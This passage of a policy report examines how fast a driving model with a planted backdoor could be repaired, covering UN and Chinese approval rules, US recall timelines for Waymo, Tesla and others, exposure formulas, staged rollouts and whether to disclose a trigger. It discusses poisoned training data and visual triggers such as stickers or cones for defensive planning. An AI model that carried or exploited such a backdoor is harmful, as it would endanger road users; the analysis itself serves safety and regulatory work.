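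The supply-chain duty is more useful. Only vehicle manufacturers can get approval under Regulation No. 155, but the Vehicle Certification Agency says they must show that they manage supplier risks, for instance through contracts. An auditor could fairly ask a carmaker how it checks its labelling firms and where its open-source checkpoints came from.

### New rules for automated driving systems

Most UN regulations cover one system at a time and were developed for cars with human drivers. On 24 June 2026, WP.29 approved the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules come in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement and leads to type approvals that other countries recognise. The global technical regulation falls under a separate 1998 agreement,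 whose parties include the US and China, and countries can build it into either type approval or self-certification.

The technical content is largely the same. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe the main duties in the global text:

- The manufacturer runs a safety management system, meaning organised processes for finding and controlling risks while it develops and operates the driving system.
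- It tests the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- It submits a safety case.
- It monitors the vehicles after release and reports on their safety.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a "structured, evidence-based argument" that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), the driving system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within the conditions it is designed for. If it needs a person to take over and nobody responds, it must bring the vehicle to a safe, controlled state.

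According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the texts rely more on these duties than on strict pass/fail tests. This approach is better suited to backdoors, which a fixed test would probably miss. In a safety case, an authority can ask how the manufacturer knows that nobody tampered with the training data, and it can reject a poor answer.

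A safety case also makes it harder to present a retrained model as an unimportant change. Suppose the case rests on a million simulated encounters with cyclists, in which the old model braked correctly in all but 20. That result applies to the old weights, so after retraining, the manufacturer has to run the simulations again or explain why the result still holds. It can repeat simulations quickly, but not months of road tests. How strictly authorities will apply this requirement to an urgent repair depends partly on guidance that is still in draft.

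Monitoring could shorten T_find, the time before anyone discovers the backdoor. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance contains report templates and thresholds for what counts as a critical occurrence. A swerve that causes a crash would presumably qualify, but a swerve into an empty lane might not, even though it would be equally good evidence of a backdoor.

Regulation No. 185 is still a draft, according to the UN's legal notice of 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), although several headlines gave the impression that it was already law. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months of the notice, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. In the EU, publication in the Official Journal then completes the process, as the European Commission (2025) explains for UN regulations in general.

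The EU can approve driverless vehicles without waiting for this, because it has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. Those rules, published on EUR-Lex, require a safety management system and documents showing that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life.

The global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. Each country that signed the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of the regulation, but can decline with a written explanation. China told the drafting session in January 2026 that its national rules would follow the global text but add more detailed provisions.

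### Filing and approval in China

China's compulsory standard GB 44496-2024 has applied to new vehicle models since 1 January 2026. Like Regulation No. 156, it requires both safeguards in the vehicle and a management system for updates.

China controls individual updates more tightly. Under a notice that the industry ministry and the market regulator issued in February 2025, a manufacturer must file an over-the-air update with the ministry before sending it. If the update changes the main technical parameters of the approved vehicle, the manufacturer must first get approval for the change. An update that removes a safety defect counts as a recall, and the manufacturer must also file a recall plan with the market regulator.

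China's rules differ most from the UN rules on small repairs. A European manufacturer that finds no effect on any approval can send the update and keep its reasons on file. In China, a manufacturer has to contact the ministry even then. This takes some time, but it prevents a manufacturer from repairing a dangerous fault without telling anyone. A public record of such repairs would help other developers that use the same labelling firm or the same checkpoint.

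The table shows where each set of rules stands in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Effect on a repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 156, original version | In force since January 2021 | Manufacturer assesses each update and asks the authority if an approval is affected |
| 01 series of amendments | Binding since 4 June 2026 | More approvals need an RXSWIN |
| RXSWIN provisions in 13 regulations | Under discussion | Clearer route for older and discontinued cars |
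| UN Regulation No. 155 | In force since January 2021 | Response within a "reasonable" time |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Draft until at least the end of January 2027 | New evidence for the safety case |
| Global technical regulation | Approved on 24 June 2026; countries must adopt it themselves | Depends on national law |
| GB 44496-2024 and the 2025 notice | In force | Filing for every update, approval for some |

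### Is there a faster route for emergencies?

Regulation No. 156 has no separate procedure for urgent updates, so a security repair goes through the same five steps as a new parking feature. An authority can deal with an urgent file first, but the regulation neither requires this nor sets a deadline for its answer.

EU law requires a manufacturer whose vehicles present a serious risk to act immediately and inform the authorities, but this duty doesn't remove the need for a type-approval extension. A carmaker that finds a backdoor could therefore have to act before it has permission to install the best remedy. It can satisfy both rules by first imposing an interim restriction, such as telling owners not to use the self-driving function, and then installing the new model once the authority agrees. This works only if owners follow the advice or the manufacturer can switch the function off remotely.

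The EU has a firmer procedure for one device, the tachograph, which records how long lorry drivers spend driving. When a security flaw is found in an approved model, the approval authorities inform the European Commission. The Joint Research Centre's *Mandatory security software updates* then lists the vulnerable versions, the version to install, its approval number, and the start date and deadline for the update.

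Carmakers have no equivalent for driving models. A public list of this kind would solve two problems that Regulation No. 156 leaves open, because owners would have to install the repair and inspectors would know exactly which versions to look for. It wouldn't speed up approval, because the new version is listed with its approval number and so must be approved first. Tachograph software is also far simpler than a driving model, so an authority can judge a new version more easily.

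China handles urgent safety repairs through its recall procedure. A manufacturer that confirms a defect must stop making and selling the affected vehicles and recall them. This gives manufacturers a strong incentive to finish the repair quickly, but also a reason to hesitate before calling a fault a defect.

### What the wait costs

No one appears to have published measurements of how long authorities take to approve an updated driving model. No public record comparable to NHTSA's quarterly recall reports shows when a manufacturer asked for an extension and when it got one. T_permit is therefore the least known of the five terms in the waiting time.

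The effect of an approval delay can still be estimated. If approval took 30 days (an invented figure), the backdoor in the running example would take effect 300 more times. For a robotaxi fleet that installs a repair in an average of 6 days, as Waymo's did in 2025, approval would take five times as long as installation. For a private fleet that averages 74 days, as in the Tesla recall, approval would make up 29% of the combined 104 days.

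The average also depends on where the cars are:

T_permit = sum over regions of (share of the fleet × wait in that region)

If half the fleet is in a country that needs no permission, 30% is in a region that takes 30 days and 20% is in one that takes 10, the average wait per car is 0 + 9 + 2 = 11 days. The manufacturer could start in the country that needs no permission at once, which would give it some evidence from real roads to show the other authorities. But an attacker who reads about the repair would know which cars still have the backdoor.

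T_permit also need not add its full length to the other delays. A manufacturer can invite the Technical Service to its validation tests, so that the validation and the Service's assessment finish at about the same time. It could also agree with the authority in advance on the tests that any retrained model must pass, so that the authority only has to check the results.

Critics of prior assessment have a strong argument when the danger is known and the repair is simple. If release 9 turns out to contain a backdoor and the repair is to reinstall release 7, which the authority approved last year, the authority would learn little from reviewing release 7 again. Each day of review leaves cars on the road with a fault that everyone agrees is dangerous. OICA's scepticism about more identification numbers is also relevant, since each extra register must be completed before an update can go out.

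The case for prior assessment is stronger when the model has been retrained. A team that has worked for days to remove a backdoor is under pressure to believe that it has succeeded, and a second group of engineers may ask about a traffic sign or manoeuvre that the team forgot. A bad update can also reach the whole fleet within days, so an error in the repair is more dangerous than the same error in one workshop. Outside review is weaker protection against the backdoor itself. If the manufacturer never found the real trigger, the Technical Service is unlikely to test for it, and both will pass a repair that has failed.

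## How quickly have driving fleets been repaired under US recall rules?

T_permit is zero at the federal level because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA acts only after an update, by investigating faults and overseeing recalls. The recall reports manufacturers must file are the best public evidence of how long the other steps take.

### Five working days to report a defect

In US law, a recall requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect, tell the owners and repair the defect free of charge. The vehicles may keep driving before the repair, and the repair may be finished before the recall begins. The word "recall" is therefore misleading, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) had to correct its initial report that Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 vehicles off the road.

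The federal vehicle safety statute, chapter 301 of Title 49 of the US Code, requires a manufacturer to conduct a recall once it learns of a defect and decides in good faith that the defect affects safety. Under 49 CFR Part 573, the manufacturer then has five working days to report the defect to NHTSA. If it doesn't have a remedy yet, it files anyway and adds the details later. Part 577 normally allows 60 days from the report to notify owners. Waymo can skip that step because it owns all its vehicles.

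The five days run from the manufacturer's decision, not from the first incident, and the law sets no fixed number of days for making that decision. A manufacturer can't avoid the deadline by never deciding, because the five days can also start when it should have recognised the defect. But that date is much harder to establish than the date of a meeting where the manufacturer made its decision.

Waymo reports recalls to NHTSA quickly once it has decided on them. Its Safety Board decided on 24 April 2026 to recall vehicles that might drive into floodwater, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA dates the company's report 1 May, five working days later. In June, Waymo took four days to report another recall.

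A developer that has already sent out a fix must still file a recall report. Waymo's update of November 2024 had reached all 1,212 affected vehicles by 26 December, but NHTSA received the recall report on 12 May 2025, more than four months later. Fixing first and filing later suits urgent repairs because paperwork does not delay the update, but the public and other developers may not learn of the fault until long after it is fixed. China requires a filing before the update goes out.

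### What the filings record

The next table covers four Waymo recalls and Tesla's recall of its Autopilot driver-assistance software. The dates for the June freeway recall come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Those for the November one come from Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

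| Recall | Vehicles | First known event | Interim restriction | Defect decision | Fix begins | Fix complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Autopilot (23V-838) | 2,031,220 | Investigation opened August 2021 | None | December 2023 | 12 December 2023 | 99% after 18 months |
| Waymo, school buses (25E-084) | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | None recorded | 2 December 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
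| Waymo, flooded roads (26E-026) | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 | Still in development on 6 May | – |
| Waymo, freeway construction (26E-035) | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | April, and again on 19 May 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (26E-086) | 4,488 | October 2026 | 11 November 2026 in California, then nationwide | Filed 19 November 2026 | Still in development on 30 November | – |

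Waymo filed another recall on 19 November, concerning intersections where a police officer directs traffic. A vehicle had followed an officer's directions and then had a collision after something briefly hid the officer from view. As with the school buses, Waymo installed the fix before filing the recall, finishing on 6 November.

Amazon's Zoox also recalled its robotaxi software in July 2026 because smoke could confuse the vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*). NHTSA had recently called on the industry to improve how driverless vehicles respond in emergencies.

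### Closed freeway lanes, in spring and again in autumn

Waymo vehicles in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced measures to improve its awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The next day the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the causes.

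Waymo installed the software fix between 16 and 29 June. The fix made the vehicles better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed vehicles that detected they might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a vehicle that had entered a zone. The company began to resume freeway trips on 25 June, four days before the last vehicle had the fix. An operator can do this safely if it knows which vehicles it has updated and sends only those onto the freeway.

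Vehicles entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The last three came after an update that Waymo sent out on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", which Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless vehicles, then banned Waymo from the state's freeways. It cited three vehicles that had entered a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another vehicle had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. The ban took effect on 11 November, according to Paoletto's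 *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), and Waymo stopped freeway trips in its other markets too.

The recall that followed covers 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November, Waymo had no final fix, and its interim remedy was to keep the vehicles off freeways. This recall is separate from the one in June, which covered only fifth-generation vehicles that could drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. The November recall also covers the sixth generation and appears to include Waymo's whole driverless fleet, so it presumably includes nearly every vehicle that received the June fix.

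The two recalls may have different technical causes. A model might now recognise cones that it would have missed in May but still mishandle a moving police roadblock. The difference matters little to road workers, and the June fix evidently did not keep Waymo's vehicles out of closed lanes.

### Where the days went

In the two Waymo recalls with a complete set of dates, most of the repair time passed before installation began. The school-bus fix began rolling out 44 days after the first known event and took 12 days to reach every vehicle. The June freeway fix began after 66 days and took 13. Installation accounted for 21% of the total time in the first case and 16% in the second. For the school-bus fix, halving the time before the rollout would have saved 22 days, while updating every vehicle instantly would have saved 12.

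The school-bus report shows that 38 of those 44 days passed between the first known event and the decision to send a fix, and the other six between that decision and the start of the rollout. NHTSA records that Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, while investigating a rise in the number of stopped school buses that its vehicles passed. The software had a feature that kept the vehicle from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After a change in how the software predicted what others would do, the software sometimes classed the vehicle as being in the school bus's way and drove on. On 30 October, the Field Safety Committee decided to send a fix outside the normal release schedule, and the rollout began after validation.

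Six days is one of the few public clues to how long it takes to validate a driving system, but it's imperfect because Waymo may have done some of the testing before the committee met. The fix also corrected a single known behaviour, whereas a model retrained to remove a backdoor would need much broader tests.

Waymo's November 2024 release was an exception to the pattern, taking 49 days to reach every vehicle. The private cars in the Tesla and Ram recalls were also exceptions, with an even longer average wait.

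Even so, the wait for Tesla's fix was far longer than the time needed to install it. NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, after cars using Autopilot had hit stationary emergency vehicles, and Tesla released the update 28 months later. Engineering explains only part of that delay, because Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and the two spent much of the time debating whether there was a defect at all. A carmaker that disputes the evidence for a backdoor could cause a similar delay.

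All these intervals start from the first known event, which is usually identified in hindsight. On 22 September 2025 Waymo's own monitoring recorded a vehicle that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. The company recognised only later that this was the first case of a fault that had reached most of the fleet about a week before the incident.

### How soon a restriction can help

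An interim restriction can take effect on the day of the incident. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle detected water on a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. It happened during severe weather in San Antonio, according to Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and the rules that respond to weather to stop all 3,791 vehicles from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. The driving model did not change, so there was nothing to retrain or validate, and the company had more time to develop the final remedy.

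A restriction adds a term to the earlier formula for the number of times a fault takes effect. Suppose it starts T_r days after the first known event, and a share r of the dangerous encounters still happens afterwards. If the repair takes T days in all, and no runtime defence catches anything, the expected number is

E = N × λ × [T_r + r × (T − T_r)]

The running example has 10,000 vehicles and ten activations a day. If T is 50 days, roughly the average wait in the school-bus recall, the backdoor takes effect 500 times without any restriction. A restriction on the first day that prevents 90% of encounters cuts this to 50. If the same restriction starts after 41 days, the time from 1 October to California's freeway ban, the total is 419. An early restriction therefore prevents more activations than any likely improvement in download or installation speed.

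A restriction has to cover the situations in which the fault appears, though. Keeping vehicles off freeways works against a fault that appears only on freeways. If a backdoor's trigger is a traffic cone and 20% of the encounters happen on freeways, the same ban leaves r at 0.8, and the backdoor still takes effect 400 times even if the ban starts at once. When nobody knows the trigger, the only restriction sure to work is to stop using the model.

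Companies don't always restrict where their vehicles drive before a repair is complete. Waymo's school-bus report mentions no such limit between September and the end of the rollout in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, wanted the company to halt operations around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That restriction would have applied for only a few hours a day and closely matched the fault.

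A restriction also does not help if the company lifts it too soon. The measures Waymo adopted after the April incidents in Phoenix did not prevent the May incidents in the Bay Area. An operator loses fares each day its cars stay off the freeway, which gives it a reason to be optimistic about its own repair.

For now, Waymo cannot make that judgment alone in California. The DMV changed the company's operating permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), and the restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo can install new software at any time but needs the state's agreement to use it on freeways. A state permit can therefore create a waiting time for robotaxis much like T_permit in Europe, although the operator loses income during the wait while the public stays protected.

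Restrictions are harder to impose on private cars. The owner decides where to drive, and an update that switches off the driving function takes as long to reach some cars as the repair would. A manufacturer could instead design the function to check online for a block before each trip, but would then have to decide what a car without a signal should do.

### Installed everywhere, but did it work?

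The completion date in a recall report is the date by which the vehicles had the new software. It does not show that the software solved the problem, and NHTSA has questioned two of the fixes in the table.

Austin's schools reported five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo's school-bus update. NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining others from 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the earlier remedy was adequate. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

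The two periods differ greatly in length, so the comparison is less damning than it sounds. The first ran 56 days, from the first known event to the end of the rollout, and the second ran 354 days, from the end of the rollout to the opening of the query. Even if incidents had become 80% less frequent after the fix, there would still have been more of them in the second period (354 × 0.2 = 71 days' worth at the earlier rate, against 56). School holidays reduce the difference somewhat. The fix may therefore have helped a great deal, as Waymo maintains, without ending the behaviour. A large reduction might be acceptable for an ordinary fault but not for a backdoor, because an attacker could use whatever remained.

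NHTSA's doubts about Tesla concern the design of the remedy, an update that added warnings and checks to keep drivers attentive while Autopilot was on. In April 2024, with about nine in ten cars updated, NHTSA opened a recall query because updated cars had crashed and its own early tests had raised concerns. It also noted that part of the remedy was optional and easy for drivers to reverse. If owners can turn off some of the protection, a 99% completion rate may overstate how many cars still have all of it.

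### Why a backdoor would be harder to repair

Waymo's faults appeared in situations its vehicles meet all the time. Police issued 12 citations for the school-bus behaviour between 25 September and 14 November 2025, or about one per 13,000 vehicle-days for a fleet of 3,067. That was enough to expose the fault, because driving past a stopped school bus is illegal and easy for a witness to recognise. When seven vehicles entered closed lanes on 18 May, engineers had several recordings of the same mistake within a day. A backdoor with an unusual trigger might produce no recordings until an attacker used it, so discovering it would probably take longer than the 44 and 66 days that passed before Waymo's fixes.

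An attacker, unlike a flood, can also respond to the repair. Someone who learns that a manufacturer has found a backdoor has a reason to use it while most vehicles still run the old model. The recall rules make this slightly worse, because the manufacturer must publicly report the conditions that set off the defect and may have to do so before a fix exists. The first version of Waymo's June freeway report to NHTSA described the causes in some detail but only outlined the remedy. A similarly detailed report on a backdoor could reveal its trigger to the public.

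A closer precedent is the first large recall over a hacking risk. In July 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two security researchers had taken control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile network. Nobody was known to have used the flaw to hurt anyone, so a manufacturer that found a dormant backdoor could hardly argue that the recall rules apply only once there is a victim. The company sent owners the new software on USB sticks, which was slow, but by then the route into the cars had already been blocked in the mobile network. A backdoor in a driving model couldn't be blocked that way, because its trigger would be something the car's cameras see, such as a traffic cone.

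A backdoor could be easier to repair in one respect, because the manufacturer can skip most of the diagnosis that took up Waymo's time if a labelling firm reports the tampering and an earlier release is clean. Most of the wait would then be for installation, which Waymo has done in 12 or 13 days.

Without such a report, the manufacturer would also find it hard to know when the repair was complete. Waymo discovered that its freeway repair was incomplete because its vehicles kept driving into closed lanes. If a backdoor repair failed, the fleet would still drive normally and the recall report would show 100% completion. The manufacturer would see no evidence of the failure until someone used the trigger again.

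## Should a fix be sent out at once or tested first?

A manufacturer with a repaired model can install it in every vehicle the same day, or keep testing it while the vehicles run the old one. Each day of testing leaves the vehicles exposed to the backdoor, but a hurried repair could introduce a new fault across the whole fleet.

### What a day of delay costs

Let U(d) be the number of vehicles that still run the bad model without any restriction on day d. With λ again standing for the average vehicle's daily encounters with the trigger, the expected number of times the backdoor takes effect is

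E = λ × [U(1) + U(2) + U(3) + …]

The sum in brackets counts vehicle-days of exposure. Two invented fleets show what drives it.

The first fleet has 4,000 robotaxis, and each meets the backdoor's trigger once every 1,000 days. Building and testing the repair takes 10 days. Installing it at a steady pace takes another 12, about as long as Waymo needed in its school-bus recall. The exposure is 40,000 vehicle-days before installation starts and 24,000 during it, so the backdoor takes effect 64 times.

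The second fleet has a million private cars. They drive for fewer hours, so each meets the trigger once in 10,000 days. The repair again takes 10 days. Then 90% of the cars install it at a steady pace over 100 days, and the rest over the following 200. The exposure is 10 million vehicle-days before installation starts and 65 million afterwards, which gives 7,500 activations.

| Change | Robotaxis | Private cars |
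|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 7,500 |
| Repair ready in 5 days instead of 10 | 44 | 7,000 |
| Installation twice as fast | 52 | 4,250 |
| Restriction after one day | 4 (every vehicle parked until repaired) | 3,800 (half the owners stop using self-driving) |

An extra week of testing would add 28 activations in the robotaxi fleet, an increase of 44%. It would add 700 among the private cars, an increase of only 9%, because slow installation causes most of their exposure. A maker of private cars would therefore prevent far more activations by persuading owners to install the fix sooner than by skipping a week of tests.

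### What a staged rollout can find

In a staged rollout, the manufacturer installs the update on a small part of the fleet and widens it if no fault appears. If a new fault occurs at a rate of p per vehicle-day, the chance that n vehicle-days pass without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If a fix causes faults at random at a rate of p per vehicle-day, the probability of seeing none in n vehicle-days is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n vehicle-days without a fault, the manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

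If a share s of a fleet of N vehicles runs the update for t days, the test covers n = sNt vehicle-days. At the highest fault rate that a clean result still allows, the whole fleet would have N × 3/(sNt) = 3/(st) faults a day. The fleet size cancels out because testing on a larger fleet rules out rarer faults, but the larger fleet also has more vehicles in which the remaining faults can appear.

| Stage, with no fault seen | Highest fault rate, 4,000 robotaxis | Highest fault rate, 1 million cars | Faults a day if the whole fleet had that rate |
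|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for 3 days | 1 in 40 vehicle-days | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 10% for 3 days | 1 in 400 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 50% for 3 days | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 2 |

Sending an update to 1% of the fleet first is a good way to find common faults. In a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis, that means 40 vehicles. If the update caused one fault in every 20 vehicle-days, those vehicles would be expected to have six faults in three days. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 vehicle-days would probably not appear in that time, but it would occur about four times a day once the whole fleet had the update.

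The same 40 robotaxis have only an 11% chance of meeting the backdoor's trigger in three days, so they provide almost no evidence of whether the repair worked. In the private fleet, 10,000 cars would be expected to meet it three times, but someone would still have to notice and recognise what had happened. If the trigger appears only when an attacker places it on the road, a stage of any size can pass without a fault while the backdoor is still there.

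The formula also assumes that the vehicle-days resemble the rest of the fleet's driving, which they don't if the first stage is in one dry city. NHTSA's record of Waymo's school-bus recall describes a fault that a gradual release didn't stop. The software that caused it dates from 20 August 2025, about a month before the first known event. If a tenth of the fleet had run that software for the 26 days before the wide release in mid-September, those vehicles would have had a 54% chance of receiving no police citations, at the later rate of one per 13,000 vehicle-days.

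The exposure model can also be used to estimate how long a stage should last. If a new fault is as harmful as an activation of the backdoor, the update does more good than harm only when the fault is rarer than the trigger. Showing that takes about 3/λ vehicle-days. For the private cars, this is 30,000 vehicle-days, or three days with 1% of the fleet. For the robotaxis, it is 3,000 vehicle-days, which would take 75 days with 40 vehicles or about a week with 400.

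### Updates that went wrong

Tesla's driver-assistance release of October 2021 is the best precedent for acting fast. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the company sent it late on a Saturday to 11,704 cars in its early-access programme. When a car woke from a standby mode, two of its chips could fail to communicate properly. The neural networks that process video then ran inconsistently and could give wrong estimates of other vehicles' speed, and some cars braked for no reason.

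Owners began reporting this on Sunday morning. Within hours Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it. On cars that had, it switched off automatic emergency braking, restored an earlier version, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault by the evening and tested a correction overnight. Tesla began sending it on Monday morning, and by Friday all but 17 cars had it. The company knew of no crashes.

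One night of testing was enough because the engineers could reproduce the fault at will in the old version and check that it no longer appeared in the new one. A developer can test a backdoor fix this way only after finding the trigger. Tesla's early-access group also worked as a first stage of the release, since the fault never reached the rest of the fleet.

A change to one system can disable another. On 10 October 2025, Jeep released an update to the infotainment system of the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025) puts the number of affected vehicles at 24,238. Faulty communication between the car's wireless unit and its hybrid control processor could make the processor reset on the road, cutting drive power without warning. *Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* describes owners who lost power while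 driving and others whose cars had to be towed.

The next day, WardsAuto reports, a company representative told owners on an internet forum not to install the update. Jeep withdrew it, but many cars already had it. By 14 October NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints, though the manufacturer knew of no accidents. The company stopped the power losses with what it called an update to its "backend policy" while it worked on a final remedy.

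Those complaints amount to about one per 121 vehicles in four days. At that rate, a first stage of 242 vehicles, 1% of the total, would be expected to produce two complaints in four days, with an 86% chance of at least one. A four-day first stage would therefore probably have spared most owners.

A rough comparison shows when such a stage is worth the delay. In the private fleet above, a car that waits four days for the repair has a 4 in 10,000 chance of meeting the trigger during that time. The Jeep update harmed at least 1 car in 121. If a backdoor activation and a loss of power are equally bad, the wait is justified when more than about one update in 20 would otherwise be as faulty as Jeep's. A backdoor that steers a car into traffic is probably worse than a stall, so the share of faulty updates would have to be higher to justify waiting.

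A Volvo brake fault from the same year is closer to a backdoor, because it stayed hidden until the driver coasted downhill for at least 90 seconds in a particular driving mode without touching the pedal. The brakes could then fail. Volvo received its first report on 13 May 2025 and reproduced the fault only on 11 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025). It knew of three accidents, none with injuries. The faulty software version had been available since April and only through dealers, as CBT News reports, so slow distribution alone did not expose the problem before it caused harm.

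Some repairs don't work. In June 2026, Ford recalled more than 387,000 vehicles for a second time after earlier fixes had failed, according to *Ford Can't Even Get Recalls Right, Has To Re-Recall Over 387,000 Vehicles* (Hughes, 2026).

### Restricting the fleet first

People who want to send a repair at once can point out that λ is only an average. An attacker can wait and place triggers along a busy road on a chosen day, and the damage then depends on how many vehicles still run the bad model that day. This is a good argument against leaving an unrepaired fleet on the road during two weeks of tests.

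The case for sending a fix at once is much weaker if the fleet is parked, because the attacker has nothing to trigger and the manufacturer can test for as long as it needs. Such a restriction also helps advocates of testing, who no longer have to justify attacks triggered while the tests are under way. For a robotaxi operator that doesn't know the trigger, parking the vehicles and then testing the fix is better than either rushing the repair or testing with the fleet in service.

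Parking the hypothetical fleet after one day prevents 60 activations but loses 60,000 vehicle-days of service, or 1,000 for each activation prevented. If the trigger occurs only on certain roads, the operator can lose much less service by avoiding those roads. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that after Waymo left the freeways in November 2026, its fleet kept running on local roads and minor state highways.

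Parking robotaxis can also lead to deaths, because their passengers still have to travel. Rivers reports Waymo's claim that its vehicles are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that figure is right, every passenger switches to a human-driven car, and human drivers would have one serious crash per 25,000 vehicle-days (an invented rate), then parking the fleet causes about one extra serious crash per 26,000 vehicle-days. It also prevents 26 activations of the backdoor in that period, so it reduces serious crashes only if more than about 4% of activations would have led to one. A backdoor that makes a car swerve could easily exceed that share. The operator could reasonably keep driving if the backdoor only makes cars stop too far from the kerb, because the share would then be below 4%.

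### What private owners give up

A private owner may have no other way to get to work, so the harm depends on how much the restriction limits use of the car. At first, NHTSA told owners of the recalled Volvos only to avoid one driving mode until they had the new software. On 15 July, a month after the recall began, about 10% of the cars still lacked the fix, and Volvo had issued a "Do Not Drive" warning for them, according to TFLcar's *Volvo Recalls Several EV, PHEV Models for Potential Brake Failure* (2025).

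Other advice is hard to follow. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V741* records that, in a separate recall over battery fires, the maker of Jeep told owners of some plug-in hybrids to park away from buildings and other vehicles until the vehicles were repaired. Someone whose only parking space is in a shared garage can't easily do that.

For a backdoor in a driving model, the natural restriction is to switch off self-driving and let the owner drive. Most owners would lose only convenience, but a blind owner, or one whose car has no steering wheel, would lose the use of the car. The manufacturer should also leave separate safety functions on where it can. Tesla's quick response in 2021 left some cars without emergency braking for about a day. That was sensible because emergency braking was at fault, but it would be a mistake in response to a backdoor if emergency braking did not depend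 on the backdoored model.

A remote block is more reliable than advice. If it reaches 95% of the million cars after one day, and the other 5% are random, activations fall from 7,500 to 470. But the cars that miss the block are probably the ones with poor connections, which also get the repair last. If they are the last 5% to install the repair, the total is about 1,400 activations. The owners of these cars need letters and phone calls before the company knows which cars the wireless repair will miss.

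Speed still matters for private cars because restrictions on them are incomplete. With half the owners following the advice, each day of testing allows another 50 activations. If an earlier release is clean, the manufacturer should send it first and take longer over the retrained model. Engineers already know how the earlier release behaves on the road, so a short stage can check mainly that it works with the car's current software. Tesla sent some of its cars an earlier release on the Sunday, a day before the correction was ready.

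### Who should learn the trigger?

Volvo's public filing gives the driving mode, slope and number of seconds that lead to brake failure. These details helped owners avoid those conditions and were of little use to criminals, who can't make a stranger coast downhill. Disclosing the trigger for a backdoor is riskier, because anyone who reads that a certain sticker makes a car swerve can print the sticker.

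Keeping the trigger secret protects against everyone except the original attacker, who chose it, and the benefit depends on how many cars are still unrepaired. Suppose imitators place triggers after publication, so that each private car meets one ten times as often. The expected number of activations then rises from 7,500 to 66,000 if the manufacturer publishes the trigger when installation begins, or to 16,500 if it waits until 90% of the cars have the repair. More than half of those 16,500 activations occur in the last 10% of the cars.

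The manufacturer should disclose the danger, because owners can't protect themselves from something they haven't heard of, and the US reporting deadline still applies. But the warning can leave out the trigger, because owners only need to know not to use self-driving until they have installed the update. The manufacturer could describe the dangerous behaviour and the affected versions in its public report, and give the regulator the exact trigger separately if the regulator agreed to keep it confidential. Volvo didn't have this option, because it had to name the driving mode in its advice to owners.

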